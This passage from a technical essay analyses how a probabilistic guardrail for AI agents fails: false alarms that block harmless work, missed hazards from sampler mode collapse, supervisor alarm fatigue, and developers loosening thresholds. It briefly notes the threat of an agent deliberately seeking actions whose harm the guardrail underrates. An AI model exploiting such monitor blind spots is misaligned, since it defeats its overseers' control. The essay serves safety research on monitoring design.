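Overrating the harm of a plausible hypothesis works differently, because there are far fewer plausible hypotheses. For the credible-set rule, an argument that Bengio and colleagues use to show that the set is finite also limits its size. Each member after the first must hold at least a share $\alpha$ of the running total, so adding it multiplies the total by at least $1/(1-\alpha)$. Since the weights cannot add up to more than 1, a set with $N$ members satisfies

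$$w(\tau_1)\left(\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right)^{N-1} \le 1.$$

If the leading hypothesis has a weight of 0.5, the set has at most 69 members when $\alpha$ is 0.01 and at most 693 when $\alpha$ is 0.001.

However, a smaller error is enough to cause a false alarm through the harm estimator. Raising the worn seal's harm from 0.001 to 0.6 takes an error of 6.4 nats, compared with more than 17 for the intruder's weight. Suppose each plausible hypothesis has an independent 1% chance of such an error. A set of 69 then contains at least one half the time, and a set of 693 does 99.9% of the time. These are worst cases, because real sets may be much smaller than the limit. Still, lowering $\alpha$ to satisfy the theorem gives the harm estimator more chances to raise a false alarm.

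### Averaging with the same faulty weights

Averaging the harm over all hypotheses instead of searching dilutes an overrated harm, but it doesn't protect against overrated weights. A normal error with standard deviation $s$ in a log weight multiplies the weight by $e^{s^2/2}$ on average. This factor is greater than 1 because an error of $+4$ nats adds much more weight than an error of $-4$ nats removes. At $s = 4$ it is about 3,000, so the estimated total weight of the million odd hypotheses averages about 6 instead of 0.002. The genuine hypotheses have a total weight of about 1, so after rescaling the weights to sum to one, the odd group holds about 86% of them. If we ignore the small harm from other causes, the average harm rises from about 6% to 87%.

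The estimated average reaches 10% at an $s$ of about 2.5 and 50% at about 3.5, and the latter is almost exactly where the product rule starts to fail. Averaging is no safer than searching in this example because it acts rather like a search. At $s = 4$, about half of the odd group's estimated weight comes from some thirty hypotheses with errors above four standard deviations. An average over a small number of proposals could still avoid this problem if it included none of the overrated hypotheses.

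These results depend on the errors averaging zero on the logarithmic scale. If they instead average zero in the weights themselves, the odd group's estimated total averages the correct 0.002, and the average harm is about right. The product rule also does well. An odd hypothesis needs an estimated weight of about 0.06 to beat the hose, so the group's total must be at least that large, and a nonnegative quantity that averages 0.002 can reach 0.06 at most about 3.4% of the time. This limit holds for errors of any shape and any number of odd hypotheses, as long as their total is right on average. Nobody appears to have measured which assumption is closer to the truth for networks that estimate the weights of hypotheses about the world.

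Even a guardrail that uses one averaged estimate can be sensitive to tiny errors. The guardrail in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues evaluates an answer by how much it would raise the estimated log-odds of harm. If the true probability of harm is one in a million with or without an answer, but the network estimates it at one in 100,000 when the system answers, the estimated log-odds rise by 2.3. To avoid infinite values, the guardrail first limits every probability to a range from $\varepsilon$ to $1-\varepsilon$. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001 would also remove this false alarm, but the guardrail would then ignore any real increase that leaves the probability below one in 10,000.

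### When the pessimism is justified

A false alarm is a mistake about what the evidence supports or what a hypothesis implies, so a harmless outcome doesn't prove that an alarm was false. If the owner checks the drain hose and finds it tight, a warning about the hose was still reasonable, because the hypothesis that it was loose had a weight of 0.2 given the evidence. This is justified pessimism, and even a guardrail with exact posteriors would show it.

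For the weight, the test is a more careful calculation with the data already available. It can compare the reported hypothesis $\tau$ with a harmless rival $\tau'$, which avoids the sum over all hypotheses:

$$\log\frac{w(\tau)}{w(\tau')} = \log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi(\tau')} + \log\frac{P_\tau(D)}{P_{\tau'}(D)}.$$

If a permanent wiring fault started a fire on 4% of runs, the probability of 500 runs without a fire would be $0.96^{500}$, or about $1.4 \times 10^{-9}$. The data therefore provide about 20 nats of evidence against this fault, and if the network gives it a weight of 0.07, that weight is an error.

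The same calculation is less decisive for the intruder. He came this afternoon, so the 500 earlier runs are equally probable with or without him, and the whole penalty of 20 nats comes from the prior. Someone who thought break-ins were much more common could choose a different prior, and those runs would not contradict it. Bengio and colleagues listed this kind of overcaution among their open problems in 2024. Whether a warning about such a hypothesis is a false alarm or justified pessimism depends on the prior. It also depends on the rule, since a designer who sets $\alpha$ below $2 \times 10^{-9}$ has chosen to be warned about the intruder.

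Errors in the harm estimate need a different check. The harm probability assumes the hypothesis is true, so looking under the dishwasher can show whether the seal is worn but not how likely a worn seal is to cause a flood. A developer could simulate 1,000 nights with a worn seal and count the floods. They would expect about one, or 600 if the network's estimate were right.

When the pessimism is justified, recalculating confirms it, and only new evidence can remove it. Suppose an inspection finds 90% of loose hoses and never mistakes a tight one for a loose one. If it finds nothing, the weight on the hypothesis that the hose is loose falls from 0.2 to about 0.024, and the owner can run the dishwasher with more confidence.

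An inspection can also refute a false alarm, but the search may then return another. An owner who has ruled out an intruder may next hear about a power surge. At $s = 4$, about nine of the million odd hypotheses outrank the hose on average, and at $s = 5$ about 290 do.

A record of such inspections would help distinguish the two cases. If the weights are accurate, about one in five hypotheses with a weight of 0.2 should be true. Suppose inspectors check 50 unrelated alarms, each with an estimated weight of 0.2, and find every hypothesis false. If the weights were accurate, the probability of that result would be $0.8^{50}$, or about one in 70,000. The test is much weaker for the smallest weights, because those hypotheses would almost always be false even if the weights were accurate.

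Pessimism is sometimes justified because an instruction's wording is ambiguous. For example, an instruction to avoid "water damage" may leave it unclear whether a damp patch counts. Bengio and colleagues want their predictor to treat such ambiguity as uncertainty, so that a dangerous reading raises the estimated harm. Asking the owner what the instruction meant would provide useful new evidence.

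### The cost of blocking harmless actions

Even a low rate of false alarms can stop a lot of useful work, because many tasks take many actions. If a task takes 50 actions and the guardrail has an independent 1% chance of wrongly blocking each one, it interrupts about 40% of such tasks. At 2%, it interrupts about 64%.

Blocking can also be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues note that they assume withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and that cases where withholding is itself risky need a separate analysis. For example, if an agent proposes to close a leaking gas valve and the guardrail blocks it because of an imaginary fault in the valve, the gas keeps leaking. For agents, they say, the system needs a cautious default action, which may be something other than doing nothing.

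The people who supervise the guardrail may also stop trusting it. Suppose it checks 10,000 actions a day, of which ten are dangerous. If it catches all ten and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it raises about 110 alarms, about 100 of them false. A supervisor who can override the guardrail will soon learn that most of its alarms are false.

Hospitals have a similar problem with bedside monitors, and call it alarm fatigue. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites figures of about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care, with over 80% requiring no intervention. In one survey that *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* reviews, 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* found an average fatigue score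 of 27.6 among nurses who said fewer than 30% of alarms needed no action, and 35.4 among those who put the figure above 70%. These surveys rely on self-reports, and fatigued nurses might simply remember more useless alarms.

*Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) notes that people in psychology experiments quickly learn to ignore alarms that are often false, or to respond more slowly, but that little hospital data supported the existence of alarm fatigue. The study tested whether nurses in a children's hospital responded more slowly after many alarms that needed no action. The paper describes the study as exploratory because the sample was small.

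Bonafide and colleagues also avoided calling alarms "true" or "false", because other studies use these words in different ways. An alarm that needs no action may come from a faulty reading or from a correct one that turns out not to matter. A guardrail's supervisor would face both kinds, since false alarms and justified pessimism both block actions that would have done no harm. So removing every estimation error might still leave too many warnings.

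A follow-up, *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017), found that fewer than 1% of alarms needed action and that nurses took more than ten minutes to respond on average. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reports that its researchers found an average response time of under one minute for the alarms that did need action. Nurses may therefore be sensibly ignoring useless alarms, using what they know about the patient. But the average for the alarms that needed action must rest on few cases, because there were so few of them.

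The comparison with a guardrail depends on whether its supervisors could also tell which warnings matter. They could read the reported hypothesis, and might immediately dismiss one about an intruder who rewires dishwashers. In a chemical plant or a large computer network, an absurd hypothesis might be much harder to recognise, especially if the search has favoured hypotheses that look credible. *Assessment of nurses interventions in the Management of Clinical Alarms* quotes a rule of thumb that people who can judge an alarm only by its reputation respond to about 90% of alarms from a system they consider 90% reliable, and to about 10% if they consider it 10% reliable. In the example with 110 alarms, supervisors following this rule would act on about one of the ten real warnings. The rule is a second-hand claim that the study did not measure, so the figure only roughly indicates how much protection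 a guardrail could lose.

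## How can the search miss a real hazard?

Supervisors who have learned to ignore alarms may let a real hazard through, but a guardrail can also miss a hazard without raising any alarm. This happens when the search fails to report a credible hypothesis that correctly predicts harm. Such a miss is harder to notice than a false alarm because the guardrail reports a low risk and the action goes ahead.

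### Which errors break the guarantee?

The credible-set rule can tolerate some estimation error if the designer corrects for it. Bengio and colleagues left this correction as an open problem in 2024. The derivation below extends their proof to give a simple version, which is not in their paper.

Suppose the estimated weights $\hat w$ sum to at most one. Suppose also that the plausibility estimator underrates the true hypothesis by at most $u$ nats, and the harm estimator underrates its harm by at most $v$:

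$$\hat w(\tau^*) \ge e^{-u}\,w(\tau^*), \qquad \hat h(\tau^*) \ge h(\tau^*) - v.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the exact weight of the truth never falls below $\delta\,\pi(\tau^*)$, so its estimated weight never falls below $e^{-u}\,\delta\,\pi(\tau^*)$. Since the running total of estimated weights cannot exceed one, an estimated weight of $\alpha$ is always enough to enter the credible set. The truth therefore stays in the set if the designer replaces $\alpha$ with $\alpha e^{-u}$. The highest harm estimate in this set, $\hat S$, is then at least $\hat h(\tau^*)$, which gives

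$$h(\tau^*) \;\le\; \max_{\tau\in\hat S}\hat h(\tau) + v.$$

In the earlier example with five equal priors of 0.2 and a $\delta$ of 0.05, $\alpha$ had to be below 0.01. Allowing for an error of 2 nats lowers this limit to about 0.0014. If $v$ is 0.1, a reported harm of 0.05 gives an upper bound of 0.15.

These assumptions limit how far the networks may underrate the true hypothesis, but not how far they may overrate a false one, as long as the weights sum to at most one. Overrating a false hypothesis can cause a false alarm, which makes the guardrail less useful, but it breaks the guarantee only if it takes too much weight from the true hypothesis, and $u$ already measures that loss.

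The search makes overrating worse because it selects for large errors, but it doesn't have the same effect on underrating. The largest of a million normal errors with a standard deviation of 4 nats averages about 19 nats. The truth, however, is one particular hypothesis, which the search did not pick for its error. If its error comes from the same distribution, an allowance of 8 nats covers it about 98% of the time. That allowance still requires dividing $\alpha$ by about 3,000, which causes more false alarms.

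The allowances also have to hold throughout the run. The error in the truth's weight may change as data arrive, and the error in its harm may differ from one action to the next. (An agent that deliberately looks for actions whose harm the guardrail underrates is a separate threat.)

The product rule has no such asymmetry. Its winner $\tilde\tau$ has an estimated product at least as large as the truth's, so

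$$\hat h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; \hat h(\tau^*)\,\frac{\hat w(\tau^*)}{\hat w(\tilde\tau)}.$$

Overestimating the winning hypothesis's weight weakens this bound as much as underestimating the true hypothesis's weight by the same factor. If the winner's estimated weight is ten times that of the true hypothesis, the reported harm can be as low as a tenth of the harm the true hypothesis predicts.

If the network overestimates the plausibility of a rival hypothesis, more independent data can offset that error, just as it can offset a rival's higher prior. This holds only if the network's errors don't grow with the data.

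### How a false hypothesis can hide a true one

Suppose a hypothesis that correctly predicts a hazard has a weight of 0.2 and a harm probability of 0.6, while a benign rival has a weight of 0.7 and a harm probability of 0.05. Many other hypotheses share the remaining 0.1 of the weight and predict no harm. An intruder is a spurious hypothesis with an estimated weight of 0.9 and a harm probability of 0.15. The guardrail blocks an action if the reported harm exceeds 0.2. The table shows the reported harm under each rule, with $\alpha = 0.1$.

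| Estimates | Product rule | Credible-set rule |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Hazard's weight underrated fourfold | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| One intruder | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Two intruders | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The action passes whenever the reported harm is below 0.2. With correct estimates, the hazard's product is 0.12 and the benign rival's is 0.035. The product rule therefore selects the rival if the network underestimates the hazard's weight by more than 1.2 nats, a factor of about 3.4. A fourfold error is enough, because it reduces the hazard's product to 0.03.

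The intruder has a product of 0.135, so it displaces the hazard even though the network estimated the hazard perfectly. But most intruders would not let the action through. An intruder that predicts harm above 0.2 makes the guardrail block the action, which is the right decision for the wrong reason. To hide this hazard, an intruder must predict harm below 0.2 and have a product above 0.12, so its estimated weight must exceed 0.6. A search for harmful hypotheses will probably return more intruders that predict a lot of harm than intruders that meet these conditions.

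Less credible hazards are easier to miss. If the hazard's weight were 0.05, its product would be 0.03, and the benign rival would score higher even with exact estimates.

Under the credible-set rule, intruders can displace the hazard from the set. One intruder leaves the hazard with $0.2/1.8$, or 11%, of the running total, which is enough to stay in, but a second cuts its share to $0.2/2.7$, or 7%, and it drops out. With two intruders, all the estimated weights add up to 2.8, which violates the assumption behind the corrected guarantee.

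Dividing every weight by 2.8 would not bring the hazard back, because the rule depends only on ratios. The hazard's weight would fall from 0.2 to 0.07, so the error would be underrating the hazard instead of overrating the intruders. Dividing $\alpha$ by 2.8 would work, but only if the designer could calculate the total.

A smaller $\alpha$ makes crowding harder. It would take 22 such intruders to push the hazard out of the set at $\alpha = 0.01$, and 222 at $\alpha = 0.001$. The action still passes only if no hypothesis left in the set predicts harm above the threshold. Harmless hypotheses add to the running total just as harmful ones do, so a developer who tested the plausibility estimator only on harmful hypotheses could miss the errors that cause crowding.

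### Regions the sampler never visits

In these examples the search considers the hazard, but a search might also never propose it. When there are too many hypotheses to list, a trained sampler, such as a GFlowNet, has to supply the candidates. An accurate sampler would miss a hazard with a weight of 0.2 in only about 1% of runs of 20 draws. If a faulty sampler gives the same hazard a probability of 0.0001, even runs of 1,000 draws would miss it about 90% of the time. A perfect plausibility estimator would not help in those runs, because it scores only the hypotheses that the sampler proposes.

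Several recent papers report that GFlowNets miss whole regions of high-scoring objects, called modes. A GFlowNet usually learns from objects it has built itself. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) notes that a region the GFlowNet is very unlikely to sample therefore contributes little to training, even if the region's true score is high.

Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Boosted GFlowNets*, explain the problem by splitting the average training loss into two parts. If training visits the neglected region with probability $Q$, then

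$$\text{average loss} = (1-Q)\,L_{\text{familiar}} + Q\,L_{\text{neglected}}.$$

The sampler first learns the familiar region, and $L_{\text{familiar}}$ falls towards zero. The second term remains, but it is tiny if $Q$ is tiny. Suppose the sampler underrates the neglected region by 10 nats. The loss is a squared logarithm, so it is about 100 there. If $Q$ is one in a million, this adds only 0.0001 to the average, and a developer watching the loss would think training had finished.

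Dall'Antonia and colleagues also prove that a sampler can have zero loss and imply the correct score for everything it draws, while giving every other object a score of zero. A network usually gives every object some probability, but that probability may be too small for the sampler to find the object in practice. Younis, Viviano and colleagues, including Bengio, point out in *Mixture of GFlowNets* (2026) that the expected number of attempts needed to reach an object grows in inverse proportion to its probability. If the only path to a hypothesis includes five steps to which the sampler gives a 1% chance each, reaching it takes about ten billion attempts. Larger batches don't help much, since the extra draws mostly return to modes the sampler has already found.

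*Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (Malek, Sharma and Lahlou, 2025) demonstrates this with a row of 100 positions. The two ends each score 101, and every position between them scores 1. The sampler starts at one end and either stops or moves on at each position. A correct sampler would stop at each end about a third of the time.

If the sampler moves on with probability one half at each position, it reaches the far end less than once in $10^{29}$ attempts. Training soon makes it stop at the near end more often, which at first makes the far end even harder to reach. In the experiment, the sampler first reached the far end after about 190,000 attempts and had not converged after 200,000. For nearly all of that time, it was missing a third of the total score on a very simple problem.

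A sampler can miss a distant mode even if random steps are added to help it explore unfamiliar regions. *Avoid What You Know* explains that such a mode may be about as improbable under random steps as under the sampler itself. In its example, where the high scores form two rings, a sampler trained with some random steps concentrated on one ring and underrepresented the more distant one.

Dall'Antonia and colleagues found the same problem on a 31 by 31 grid. For three arrangements of high scores, a single sampler settled on the easily reached modes and did not cover the distant ones. They then trained a second sampler on the scores the first had failed to capture. For the rings, without added noise, this cut the error to less than a sixth of its previous value. The network could therefore represent the distant ring, but ordinary training had not reached it.

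The choice of training loss can also affect whether a search finds every mode. *Beyond Squared Error* (2024) reports an experiment with bit sequences in which four of five runs with a common squared loss failed to find all the modes within 250,000 steps. With two alternative losses, all 15 runs found every mode.

Younis and colleagues tested samplers on a plant-breeding problem with 1,024 optimal designs, using a genetic map of wheat. They compared ways of training 64 samplers limited to 262 million draws between them. Samplers that shared one set of parameters found 20% of the optimal designs, and independent ones found 31%. When a classifier assigned the samplers to different regions and passed their discoveries between them, they found 39%.

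These figures are low for a problem with only about a million possible designs. However, the optimal designs had different scores, so even a correct sampler would rarely draw some of them. On another task, with few isolated modes, using more samplers did not help any method. Searching for a single rare hazard may be more like that task than like the one with 1,024 optima.

On a smaller grid, however, Younis and colleagues succeeded by combining four samplers that each covered a different part of the target. Together, the samplers drew all 1,024 modes almost equally often. This is encouraging for cases where designers can check coverage. But the experimenters knew where the modes were, whereas a guardrail's designer would not have a list of the hazards the sampler should find.

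Malek and colleagues tested samplers on causal diagrams, which are closer to hypotheses about the world. With 13 variables, the standard sampler scored 0.56 at distinguishing genuine arrows from absent ones, where guessing scores 0.5. Adding a second sampler that searched for the first one's errors raised the score only to 0.57. Limited data could also cause low scores, so these scores don't measure how many plausible diagrams the samplers missed. All these experiments show that the failure happens in samplers of this kind, but none involved hypotheses about harm, so they don't show how often it would happen in a guardrail.

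The design in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues partly protects against hazards that the generator fails to propose. Its estimator can compute an answer directly as well as by averaging over proposed statements, and the direct answer may reflect such a hazard if the network has learned about it. A guardrail that only takes the highest harm among the proposed hypotheses would lack this protection.

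### When reviewers run out of time

A guardrail could send its highest-scoring hypotheses to a slower but more reliable check, such as a fresh calculation or a human expert. If reviewers can check only a few, false hypotheses may use up all their time.

In the dishwasher example, with a threshold of 0.2, a warning about the loose drain hose would block the dishwasher. When the errors in the log weights have a standard deviation of 4 nats, about nine of the million odd hypotheses outrank the hose, so reviewers who check the top ten would reach it about 63% of the time. At 5 nats, the top ten almost never includes it. The example is invented, but it shows how quickly a fixed number of reviews can become inadequate as the errors grow.

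Near-copies could make this worse. Versions of the intruder story might fill all ten places, and reviewers who dismissed one would learn little from the other nine. Ten dismissals also wouldn't be evidence that the dishwasher is safe. The odd hypotheses had almost no true weight, so ruling them out leaves the weight of the loose hose at about 0.2.

Whether the hazard gets through depends on when the guardrail allows the action. If it blocks the action until reviewers have dealt with every alarm, the hazard doesn't get through, but very little work gets done. If it allows the action once reviewers have dismissed the top ten alarms, the dishwasher may run with a loose hose. A busy organisation would have a strong incentive to choose the second policy.

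### Loosening the guardrail after false alarms

Developers who see too many false alarms may raise the threshold. In the earlier table of dishwasher errors, the three false hypotheses had estimated harms of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.7 would stop the first alarm but not the other two. It would also let through the real hazard in this section, which has a harm probability of 0.6. Because the search favours overestimates of harm, false alarms may have higher estimated harms than genuine warnings, and a higher threshold would then remove the genuine warnings first.

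Raising $\alpha$ is also risky. The hazard accounts for $0.2/0.9$, or 22%, of the running total, so an $\alpha$ of 0.25 excludes it even when every estimate is exact. Raising $\alpha$ can also violate the condition on $\alpha$ that the guarantee requires, without the developer knowing.

Experience after the guardrail is loosened may be misleadingly reassuring. Suppose one action in 10,000 involves a hazard with a 60% chance of harm, and the guardrail now allows every such action. There would be about a 94% chance that none of the next 1,000 actions causes harm.

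Developers might instead retrain the networks on false alarms. This could correct real overestimates, but the records may be one-sided because blocked actions cannot go on to cause harm. If most of the examples about leaks are dismissed alarms, the plausibility estimator may learn to give every leak a lower weight. If the hazard in this section is a leak, an error of 2 nats reduces its weight from 0.2 to 0.027. Its product is then 0.016, less than the benign rival's 0.035, and with $\alpha$ at 0.1 the hazard also falls out of the credible set, so the search would miss it.

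Choosing between several versions of a network can have a similar effect without any new training data. Suppose a developer tries ten versions and keeps the one that raises the fewest alarms, which is in effect a second search, for underestimates. If the number of alarms depends on an error shared by all of a version's log weights, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 nat, the version they keep underrates hazards by about 1.5 nats on average. The product rule misses the hazard in the example once the underestimate exceeds 1.2 nats.

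The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues would forbid developers from choosing between versions of the predictor by what happens after deployment, mainly because this kind of selection could train it to influence the world. Later training runs can include new observations. Since the training data distinguish facts from claims, a dismissed alarm would presumably enter as a record that a supervisor dismissed it, not as proof that there was no danger. But these restrictions apply to training the predictor, so a developer could still respond to a series of false alarms by raising the guardrail's threshold.

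## What has happened when other fields searched learned models for extreme cases?

Most of the false alarms and missed hazards described so far come from calculations on invented examples. No published experiment appears to test the full search with neural networks estimating both plausibility and harm. Bengio and colleagues' exploding bandit experiment is the only direct test of the search, and it used exact calculations throughout.

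Two papers from 2026 come near. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) concerns networks that score the individual steps of a language model's reasoning. Several networks score the same step, and the method treats each score as a hypothesis about how good the step really is. Hypothesis $m$ gets a weight proportional to

$$e^{\ell_m/\beta_1}\; e^{-r_m/\beta_2},$$

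where $r_m$ is the reward it predicts, $\ell_m$ measures its reliability, and the two constants set how much each factor counts. Like the product rule, this multiplies credibility by pessimism. Suppose three networks with reliability weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 predict rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Their ordinary weighted average is 0.79. With $\beta_2$ at 0.5, the pessimistic factor raises the third network's weight to 0.34 and lowers the average to 0.60. But the method averages over a fixed set of networks and does not search for new hypotheses, so it has few chances to pick up an extreme error.

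*DreamGuard* (2026) tests a guardrail for AI agents that uses a learned model of how risk develops over a series of actions. On one benchmark, the guardrail scored 96.3% on a measure of whether it steps in before the first hazardous action. The paper attributes this to a running estimate of risk that preserves weak early signs of danger. This is good evidence that a learned world model can help a guardrail, but it doesn't show what happens when a search compares rival hypotheses.

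The remaining evidence comes from fields that search learned models for something other than harmful hypotheses. Most of it predates 2025, so the exact figures are outdated, but the ways the searches failed are still informative.

### Searching a traffic model for crashes

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) describes STRIVE, a method that searches for traffic situations in which a self-driving car's planner, the software that chooses its path, would cause a crash. Like the guardrail's search, STRIVE looks for situations that are both plausible and harmful, and it uses a neural network to judge plausibility.

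STRIVE uses a network trained on recorded drives. The network represents the next six seconds of each vehicle's motion as a short list of numbers, assigns each list a probability density, and can turn any list into a path that obeys basic vehicle physics. STRIVE starts from a recorded scene and uses gradients to jointly adjust the numbers for every vehicle except the planner's car. The goal is to make one of those vehicles collide with the planner's car while keeping the motion probable, staying close to the recorded scene, and avoiding other collisions.

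STRIVE can't compute gradients through the planner, so it uses the traffic model to predict the planner's path and keeps correcting this prediction by running the planner itself. For a rule-based planner, the final prediction was off by 1.23 metres, or about 30% of the car's length. A scenario counts as a crash only if the actual planner crashes, so an error in the learned prediction can waste a search but can't produce a false crash.

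The rule-based planner crashed in 27.4% of the scenarios after the search, compared with 1.2% of the same scenes before it. A second planner, which replayed the recorded path and could not react, crashed in 43.7%. Rempe and colleagues started the search from fewer than 500 scenes, which they had picked from 1,200 as likely to produce a useful collision.

The traffic model's training data contained no crashes, and a strong penalty for improbable motion made it hard for the search to make any vehicle collide with the planner. Rempe and colleagues therefore reduced the penalty almost to zero for whichever vehicle was closest to colliding. If the method assigns a 95% probability to a vehicle being the closest, that vehicle's penalty shrinks to 5% of the usual value, and motion that is 20 nats less probable adds no more penalty than 1 nat normally would.

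The designer of a guardrail could face the same choice. If the training data contain few disasters, the plausibility estimator may underrate every hypothesis that predicts one, and the search will miss real hazards. The designer could relax the plausibility requirement for harmful hypotheses so that the search finds these hazards, but the requirement would then offer little protection against false alarms.

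To measure realism, Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with a simpler search that adjusted one vehicle's acceleration without using the learned traffic model. They used the replay planner and included only scenes in which both methods caused a crash.

| Measure | STRIVE | Without the traffic model |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration of the colliding vehicle (m/s²) | 0.98 | 2.00 |
| Collisions with areas closed to traffic | 10.8% | 16.5% |
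| Distance from the nearest recorded path (m) | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Improbability under the traffic model (negative log-likelihood) | 323.4 | 962.9 |
| Crashes that the planner could have avoided | 83.5% | 73.4% |

STRIVE does better on every measure. But the improbability score comes from the same traffic model that guided the search, so it isn't an independent check. The first three measures are more convincing, but they show only that STRIVE's scenarios are more realistic than those from a crude method. They don't measure how likely such a crash is on a road.

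Some crash scenarios are useless for improving a planner because no driver could have escaped, for example when several cars squeeze the planner's car from all sides. STRIVE therefore runs a second search, which keeps the other vehicles on their paths and looks for a path that would have avoided the crash. If it finds none, STRIVE discards the scenario. The second search found such a path in 86.8% of the crashes with the rule-based planner and 82.4% of those with the replay planner. Since 27.4% of the initial searches against the rule-based planner produced a crash, about 24% produced a usable scenario.

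This filter tests whether a scenario is useful, not whether it is plausible. A careless driver can hit a car from behind in a way that the car's planner could not have prevented, and STRIVE discarded collisions from behind more often than any other type. A guardrail should not copy this filter, because a hazard with no escape is an especially good reason to block an action.

The search found a real weakness in the rule-based planner, which couldn't change lanes and so couldn't avoid many of the head-on collisions and collisions from behind. Adding the generated scenarios to the planner's tuning data cut its crash rate on held-out generated scenarios from 68.6% to 51.4%, but raised the rate in ordinary traffic from 4.6% to 6.0%. Rempe and colleagues then gave the planner a second group of settings for dangerous situations, with a learned classifier to choose between the two. This brought the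 crash rate in ordinary traffic back to 4.6%, and the rate on the generated scenarios was 54.3%.

A search over a learned model can find genuine hazards when something more reliable checks the harm, which is encouraging for the guardrail. But STRIVE could run the real planner hundreds of times in simulation, whereas a guardrail usually can't try the action to see what happens. STRIVE could also spend six to seven minutes on a search with ten vehicles, while a guardrail has to answer as the agent waits.

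### Accurate on average, wrong about failure

Engineers have a similar problem when they estimate the probability that a bridge or a reactor will fail. Each simulation may take hours, so they often replace the simulator with a *surrogate*, a fast approximation such as a polynomial fitted to a limited number of runs. They can then evaluate the surrogate on millions of random inputs and count the predicted failures.

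*Evaluation of failure probability via surrogate models* (Li and Xiu, 2010) shows that an extremely accurate surrogate can still give the wrong failure probability. The system fails on input $z$ when its safety margin $g(z)$ is negative. In the paper's simplest example, the margin is always exactly zero, so the system never fails. A surrogate that always returns $-1/N$ has an error of only $1/N$, which can be made as small as we like by increasing $N$, but it predicts failure for every input.

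A second example uses a standard method to fit a polynomial surrogate. The input is equally likely to be anywhere between $-1$ and $1$. The margin is $-1$ for negative inputs and 0 for positive ones, so the true failure probability is 0.5. As the polynomial gets more terms, its average squared error shrinks to zero. But for positive inputs it still oscillates around the true value of zero and is below zero about half the time. The surrogate therefore counts about half of the safe inputs as failures and gives a failure probability of about 0.75, however many terms it has.

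Both examples depend on many inputs lying exactly on the boundary between safety and failure, which is unusual. If the probability of landing on the boundary is zero, a surrogate whose average error shrinks to zero eventually gives the right failure probability. But when failures are rare, the surrogate may have to be very accurate before this happens, because the fraction of inputs it gets wrong can easily be larger than the failure probability, even if that fraction is only one in 1,000.

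Li and Xiu correct the surrogate by running the true model wherever the surrogate's value lies within some distance $\gamma$ of zero. Outside this band, the surrogate can confuse safety with failure only if its error exceeds $\gamma$. If its root-mean-square error is $e$, then at most a fraction $(e/\gamma)^2$ of inputs can have such an error. To keep the error in the failure probability below $\epsilon$, it is therefore enough to choose

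$$\gamma > \frac{e}{\sqrt{\epsilon}}.$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the band must extend slightly more than 1 on either side of zero, which is a hundred times the typical error. A better surrogate allows a narrower band and fewer runs of the true model, but even a poor surrogate gives the right answer if the band is wide enough.

Engineers rarely know $e$ in practice, so Li and Xiu also propose a method that sorts the random inputs by how close the surrogate's value is to zero. It runs the true model on the inputs in batches of 100, starting with the closest, and stops when a batch leaves the estimated failure probability unchanged. They tested the method on a simple decay equation with a million random inputs. Running the true model on all of them gave a failure probability of 0.003561.

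| Order of the polynomial | Runs of the true model | Error in the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 428,900 | 0.0057 |
| 3 | 28,700 | 0.0007 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.0025 |
| 7 | 6,000 | 0.00049 |
| 9 | 600 | 0.00058 |
| 11 | 300 | 0 |
| 15 | 200 | 0 |

With the best surrogates, 200 or 300 runs matched the result of a million. In another test, the surrogate could never become exact because it left out part of the true function, but with enough terms it still matched the full calculation after 600 runs.

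With a fifth-order polynomial as the surrogate, the method stopped after only 1,000 runs with an error of 0.0025, about 70% of the correct probability. It stopped because a batch of runs near the boundary barely changed the estimate, even though the surrogate was still wrong further away. With a straight line as the surrogate, the method used more than 400,000 runs and still finished with an error larger than the probability itself.

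This approach is still used. Gaymann, Cardenas and colleagues (2026) build on it to estimate the probability of rare failures, and their method is designed especially for systems with many uncertain inputs.

A guardrail also has a boundary, the threshold on harm, and an error matters most when it moves an estimate across that threshold. But the estimates with the largest errors that a search finds need not be close to the threshold. In the dishwasher example, the network estimated a 0.6 probability that a worn door seal would cause a flood, when the true probability was 0.001. With a threshold of 0.5, rechecking every estimate between 0.45 and 0.55 would have missed this error.

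The guarantee also assumes random inputs. The surrogate may still put one input in 10,000 on the wrong side of the boundary, which hardly affects a failure probability of 10%. But a search through tens of thousands of candidates would probably find such an input, and a search for high harm would favour it if the surrogate had overrated its harm.

### When the most probable translation is blank

In most of these fields, nobody can find a network's highest score, so it is hard to know whether a bad result comes from the network or from an incomplete search. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) separated the two for machine translation in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*.

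A translation network gives each possible translation a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its words. There are too many translations to list, so translation programs use *beam search*, which builds translations word by word and keeps only the best few partial ones at each step. This often misses the most probable translation. Stahlberg and Byrne used an exact search to find it, relying on the fact that adding a word can only lower the probability. Once a partial translation is less probable than a complete one already found, the program can drop it and every translation that begins with it.

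They tested 2,169 sentences translated from English into German. The BLEU score below measures overlap with a human translation, and higher is better.

| Search | BLEU score | Sentences where it missed the highest probability | Blank translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the most probable next word | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search with 10 partial translations | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

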